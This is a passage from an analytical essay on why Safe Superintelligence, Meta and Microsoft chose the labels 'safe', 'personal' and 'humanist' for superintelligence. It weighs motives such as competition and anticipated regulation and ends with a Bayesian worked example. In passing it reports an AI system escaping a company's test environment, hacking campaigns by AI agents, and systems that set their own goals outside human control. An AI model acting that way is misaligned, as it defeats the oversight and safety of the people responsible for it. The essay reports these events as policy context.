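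There is less evidence that the developers expected condemnation. Suleyman knew that some people condemned the goal, because the Statement on Superintelligence's website carried a comment from him. On the day Suleyman announced his team, Albergotti wrote that merely using the word "superintelligence" was "sure to raise eyebrows in the AI safety world". But this condemnation already existed, so Suleyman didn't have to anticipate it. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter answered fears about lost jobs and concentrated power, which people can have without wanting to stop superintelligence. Sutskever predicted that governments and the public would want to act once AI felt powerful. This is a fairly clear forecast of a norm, but he made it seventeen months after he named his company.

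A norm is harder for a company to deal with than unpopularity, which it can often reduce by spending money. For example, CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* describes intense public opposition to the industry's data center construction on environmental and economic grounds. Zuckerberg responded with promises about electricity prices and water, and with a fund for the communities where Meta builds, which Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports will start with $1 billion. A neighbor who objects to a data center because of her electricity bill may stop objecting if the bill doesn't rise, but paying for local projects won't change the mind of someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence.

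Meta did expect new laws. Platformer reports that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. State AI laws cover much besides superintelligence, so this is poor evidence that Meta expected a norm against superintelligence. It does show that Meta had more direct ways to influence the rules than calling its superintelligence "personal".

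Suleyman mentioned norms and laws in his essay, but on the same day he told Goldman and Kahn that David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, was "totally right" and that "we should accelerate". He added that developers should go as fast as they can without causing harm, so he wasn't contradicting himself. Still, siding publicly with an official who wanted less regulation would have been odd if he had thought a prohibition was close.

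The labels also differ in how useful they are to rule-makers. Suleyman's version of "humanist" includes limits on fields and on autonomy, which a regulator could turn into tests, while "safe" comes with no test. "Personal" included nothing similar in 2025, but in August 2026 Zuckerberg began using it in requests to the government. He wrote that individuals "should have access to personal superintelligence", with restrictions only "when truly required", and presented his plan to share unfinished models with the government as a way to avoid delaying that access. This comes close to using the label's wording to ask for an exception. However, he asked more than a year after adopting the label, so the request is better evidence of how he uses "personal" now than of why he chose it.

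| Premise | "Safe" | "Personal" | "Humanist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the project apart from the bare goal | Partly | Mainly from rivals' "centralized" version | Yes, by Suleyman's account |
| Developer expected condemnation of the bare goal | No direct evidence from 2024 | Expected complaints about jobs and power | Knew that critics already condemned it |
| Developer expected a norm | Predicted one in 2025, after choosing the label | Expected regulation of AI in general | Raised norms and laws himself |
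| Offers rule-makers terms | No | Since August 2026 | Yes |

### Rival explanations

At least four other motives could have led developers to choose the same labels. A developer's motive would likely affect when it announced a label, whom it addressed, what it gave up and whether it let outsiders judge the result.

| Explanation | Timing | Main audience | Costs accepted | Outside judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
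| Anticipation of a norm | Before the norm settles | Lawmakers, regulators, the public | Gives up what the norm would probably forbid | Seeks recognition from rule-makers |
| Competition | During a product launch or hiring drive | Customers, recruits, investors | Few | Leaves it to the market |
| End of Microsoft's contractual limit | Soon after 28 October 2025 | Investors, partners, recruits | None | No prediction |
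| Sincere belief about design | Once the developer is free to act, and in line with earlier views | Other researchers, or nobody in particular | Accepts costs even if nobody notices | Welcomes it if it would improve the design |
| Reply to existing criticism | Soon after the criticism | Critics and the press | Enough to answer the complaint | Appeals to people the critics trust |

The end of the contractual limit only partly explains Microsoft's announcement, because the company could have announced the same team without the word "humanist".

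A developer can have several of these motives at once. It might sincerely want a controllable machine, expect that the law will eventually require one, and mention both to job applicants. The view that the labels show developers expected a norm matters only if it explains something the other motives do not.

### "Safe" and sincere belief

Sincere belief, as an explanation for the label, fits "safe" best, because the name described work Sutskever had already been doing at OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence has also had no product income. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) noted that the company had not given even a public demonstration in two years.

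Investors have carried most of that cost, however. According to Globes, Sutskever has raised $7 billion for a company with a little over 50 employees, and some of his backers are thought to be pressing him for progress toward a product. A scientist who just wanted to do research without interruption might like this arrangement whatever he thought about safety.

Competition probably contributed too. "Safe" was an attractive name to researchers who shared Leike's distrust of OpenAI and were thinking of leaving. It also answered Leike's criticism, although he had aimed it at OpenAI, not Sutskever.

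The company's secrecy is hard to reconcile with the view that it chose its label because it expected a norm. If Sutskever expected lawmakers to permit only safe superintelligence, he would want them, or scientists they trusted, to see why his own qualified. But the outsider known to have seen the research is Nvidia, an investor. Sutskever may plan to approach regulators later, but waiting two years makes little sense if he wants to influence a norm while it is forming.

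### "Personal" and competition

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg's July 2025 letter followed a recruitment spree in which Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One package was reportedly worth a billion dollars. The timing is what one would expect from competition, and so is the content, since Zuckerberg spent much of the letter contrasting Meta with its rivals.

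Zuckerberg did the same a year later. Fortune (2026) noted that Meta has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and quoted his claim that most other laboratories build AI "for companies, governments, or other institutions". If Meta's models are not the most capable, he has a reason to ask people to judge AI companies by whom they serve.

Meta has given up little for the label so far. PPC Land, a trade publication about online advertising, noted that the 6,500-word essay never mentions advertising, Meta's main business. The private mode might cost Meta some revenue if the company could otherwise have used people's conversations with their agents to target advertisements. But Zuckerberg did not promise to keep advertisements out of the agents.

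Daly called the essay "a shareholder letter dressed up as a humanitarian manifesto" that offered investors an enormous market, politicians American leadership, and regulators an independent board. In Daly's account, rule-makers were one of several audiences Zuckerberg had in mind. Platformer found that his policy proposals, such as faster data-center construction and legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's output), "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". This fits well with a competitive motive, but it doesn't rule out that Meta expected a norm, since a company that expected one would also ask for rules that suited it.

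### "Humanist" and mixed motives

Microsoft is the hardest of the three to judge, because nearly every explanation fits some of what it did. Either the contract or a wish to reply to the Statement on Superintelligence could explain the date of Suleyman's announcement. Axios saw the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in an "expensive and crowded race", which suggests a competitive motive.

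Microsoft also addresses several audiences. Suleyman ended his essay by inviting researchers to apply for jobs. In mid-2026, Microsoft AI's home page displayed "Humanist Superintelligence" in large type above its models and endorsements from customers, including the advertising group WPP and the food company Land O'Lakes. But Suleyman also used his essay to call for conversations with regulators and the public. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) lists governments among the intended readers of the code of conduct.

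Suleyman told Albergotti that keeping people in control would require giving up some capability, and called this "a very tough tradeoff". Albergotti thought the concern was genuine, because Suleyman had been talking about such dangers long before ChatGPT. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* (2023) also treated containment as the central problem with AI, two years before he used the label.

Albergotti also saw a business reason. He wrote that Microsoft's customers "would be happy with average intelligence with superhuman reliability", because someone has to watch unpredictable software. If so, Microsoft might earn more by giving up some capability in exchange for control. Doing so would then be weak evidence of its motive, since a sincere developer, an ambitious one and one expecting a norm would all be willing to do the same.

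Suleyman's attitude to outside judgment is more informative. In September 2026 he told CNBC that "Regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word", according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. He compared AI developers' responsibilities to those of carmakers with defective vehicles, and spoke approvingly of standards bodies that involve industry, the public and Congress. A company interested only in customers would have little reason to invite regulation, although large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Of the three developers, Suleyman provides the most evidence of having expected a norm, but a sincere belief in containment would explain most of it.

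### Developers who use the bare noun

If AI developers widely expected a norm against superintelligence, few of them would use the word without a qualifying label. OpenAI's leaders use it freely. According to Goldman and Kahn, Altman has written that OpenAI knows how to build AGI and has begun to look beyond it to superintelligence. He knows how alarming the idea is, because in 2015 he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Platformer reports. Newer companies have been just as open. Reflection AI, a start-up founded by two former Google DeepMind researchers, announced in March 2025 that it would build "superintelligent autonomous systems", beginning with software that writes code.

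Governments have also adopted the word "superintelligence". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports on a voluntary agreement of 29 September called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it, including Meta and Anthropic but not Microsoft. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, although the Chinese government's statement called it an AI dialogue.

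These official names are weaker evidence than they seem, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and a company that signed the accord was accepting the president's vocabulary. Still, any stigma attached to the term did not stop six companies from signing a document with it in the title.

A developer who uses the bare noun may still expect a norm. At the end of November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called on laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want safeguards in place before each step up. Their proposal describes a permitted version of superintelligence without an adjective, because it sets the limit by degree of intelligence. It is also a much more direct attempt to shape a norm than calling a project "safe" or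 "humanist". A developer who expected a norm in 2024 or 2025 could have made a similar proposal.

### Developers who avoid it

Anthropic mostly does not call its goal "superintelligence." In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" and said he disliked "AGI" because it was imprecise and had picked up hype and science-fiction associations. The system he described would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is close to Hardin's definition of superintelligence. Anthropic does use the word when describing the danger. According to Goldman and Kahn, it has a team that studies how to control a hypothetical future superintelligence.

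"Powerful AI" seems a less risky defense than a qualifying label, because it alarms fewer people and contains no promise that critics could quote against the company. If the three developers had feared only disapproval of the word "superintelligence", they could have followed Anthropic's example and used "powerful AI" instead.

A developer who wanted to shape the exceptions to a norm would have another reason to keep the word "superintelligence". Every definition of superintelligence in the proposed bans depends at least partly on what a system can do, so a company could not escape them by calling its system "powerful AI". It would also lack an established argument for an exception, while a developer who had spent years explaining why humanist superintelligence differs from the dangerous kind could present that argument to legislators. Anthropic's choice is therefore good evidence against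 the view that developers simply feared stigma, but weaker evidence against the view that they expected a norm. Since Amodei's stated objection was to hype, his choice may not have been a defense at all.

### The labels after July 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of whether developers chose their labels with rules against some kinds of AI in mind. The attack on Hugging Face in July and Amodei's call in September for slower development, which Altman supported, made such rules more likely. Developers who had anticipated them should then have used their labels more, given them clearer criteria and drawn lawmakers' attention to them. Those who had chosen their labels for marketing could have softened or dropped them once the word "superintelligence" became an embarrassment.

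The label "safe" hardly changed. The company's announcement with Nvidia in late July still did not explain what safety would require. An AI system had just escaped from another company's test environment, so the announcement was a good opportunity to explain what the company would have done differently.

In August Zuckerberg turned "personal" from a description of a product into a theory of safety, and gave Meta's independent directors some power over releases. But he used the label to argue against the kind of norm other people wanted, one that would slow AI companies down, rather than to accept tighter limits on development. He warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. This is consistent with him expecting such a norm, though he could have made the same argument to protect Meta's release schedule.

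The label "humanist" changed most, and the change began before July. In January 2026 Suleyman argued that developers must be able to contain a system, by enforcing limits on what it can do, before they try to align it. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reports that he dismissed alignment without such limits as "asking nicely". On a podcast, he described superintelligence as a system that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates outside human control, and called this "the anti-goal", a definition that excludes humanist superintelligence.

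The September code made the label much more specific, but Microsoft also made the word "superintelligence" less prominent by titling the code "Humanist AI". Tom's Guide's *Microsoft AI chief warns Anthropic's Claude training could have a 'disastrous impact'* quotes Suleyman as wanting "incredible AI" but "not superintelligence at any cost". He added, "We'll happily trade some autonomy for control." He still used "Humanist Superintelligence" that month, according to Asianet Newsable. dpa-AFX's *Microsoft AI Releases Draft Code Of Conduct For MAI Models* (2026) reports that Microsoft still described superintelligence as the most consequential technology of the time.

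Microsoft has also drafted exceptions. According to Help Net Security, the code acknowledges that authorized organizations in fields such as national security and defensive cybersecurity may need capabilities that customers cannot normally turn on. Negotiators argue over this sort of detail when they write a prohibition, but any company that sells to governments would need such a provision, so it is not a sign that Microsoft expected a prohibition.

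Microsoft began drafting the code before the July attack, but it used such incidents to justify publishing it. In a statement quoted by ITPro, the company said that recent hacking campaigns by AI agents "prove that there's no time to waste".

In November 2025 Suleyman contrasted humanist superintelligence with a race to AGI. In September 2026 he contrasted it instead with Anthropic's willingness to treat its Claude models as possibly conscious, which he feared would make AI impossible to control. The headline of Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) uses his phrase for machines that have their own goals and compete with people. Attacking Anthropic over this would do little to protect Microsoft from a ban on superintelligence, but it would help distinguish Microsoft from a competitor. It is also what one would expect if Suleyman believes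 what he says.

By November Microsoft was also using "humanist" without "superintelligence" in other places. *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, appeared on a Microsoft website called The Humanist Review of AI. If "superintelligence" becomes too unpopular, Microsoft can drop the word and keep "humanist", but Safe Superintelligence would have to change its name.

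Under pressure, one label became stricter, one became more combative and one stayed the same. This is weak support for the view that developers expected a norm, since we would then expect all three to become stricter. A label's later use is also an uncertain guide to the original motive, because a company that chose a word to attract engineers in 2025 could have discovered in 2026 that it was useful against regulators.

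### A worked example

Bayes' theorem helps show how much a label should change our minds. It combines a prior, the probability we give a claim before seeing the evidence, with two likelihoods, the probabilities of seeing that evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose we give a probability of 0.3 to the claim that a developer expected a norm and wanted to shape its exceptions. If the claim is true, we think there is a 0.8 chance that the developer would put a reassuring adjective before "superintelligence". It might instead avoid the noun, as Anthropic does, or propose a rule, as OpenAI did. If the claim is false, we still think there is a 0.5 chance of an adjective, because competition, sincere belief or a reply to critics could also produce one. After we see the label, the probability is

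(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41.

The label makes the claim somewhat more likely, but it is still more likely false than true, because the *likelihood ratio* is only 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5). A label would be stronger evidence if developers with other motives rarely used one.

To combine the evidence from the three labels, we have to treat the claim as being about all three developers together. We can then use odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.6 once for each label gives odds of about 1.76, or a probability of 0.64.

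This calculation treats the labels as independent, and they probably aren't. Zuckerberg and Suleyman could both see that Sutskever had put an adjective before "superintelligence" and raised a great deal of money. Suleyman could also see Zuckerberg's label. If they were likely to copy the pattern whether or not they expected a norm, their labels add little evidence. Suppose each later company had a 0.85 chance of using an adjective if the claim is true and a 0.75 chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio for each of their labels then falls to about 1.13, and the three labels together give the claim a probability of about 0.47.

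A passage in which a developer openly asks for norms is better evidence that the developer expected one than a label is. Suppose a developer who expected a norm was four times as likely to write Suleyman's sentence about "societal boundaries, norms and laws" as one who did not. The odds that the developer expected a norm were about 0.69 after one label, and multiplying them by 4 gives 2.74, or a probability of 0.73. This figure applies only to Microsoft, because Safe Superintelligence's founding statement and Zuckerberg's 2025 letter contain no such passage.

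| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 |
| One label | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Three labels, treated as independent | 4.1 | 0.64 |
| Three labels, the later two partly copied | 2.1 | 0.47 |
| One label and a passage that asks for norms | 6.4 | 0.73 |

The ratio of 4 may be too high, because Suleyman had been arguing for containment since at least 2023 and might well have asked for norms and laws in any essay about superintelligence. If a developer who expected a norm was only twice as likely to write the passage as one who did not, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.58.

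The prior matters at least as much. Someone who started at 0.1, perhaps because companies usually choose names for commercial reasons, would reach only 0.42 after counting both the label and the passage at the full ratio of 4. Someone who started at 0.5 would reach 0.86. Two readers could therefore agree about what Suleyman wrote and still disagree about his motive because they began with different views of how companies choose names.
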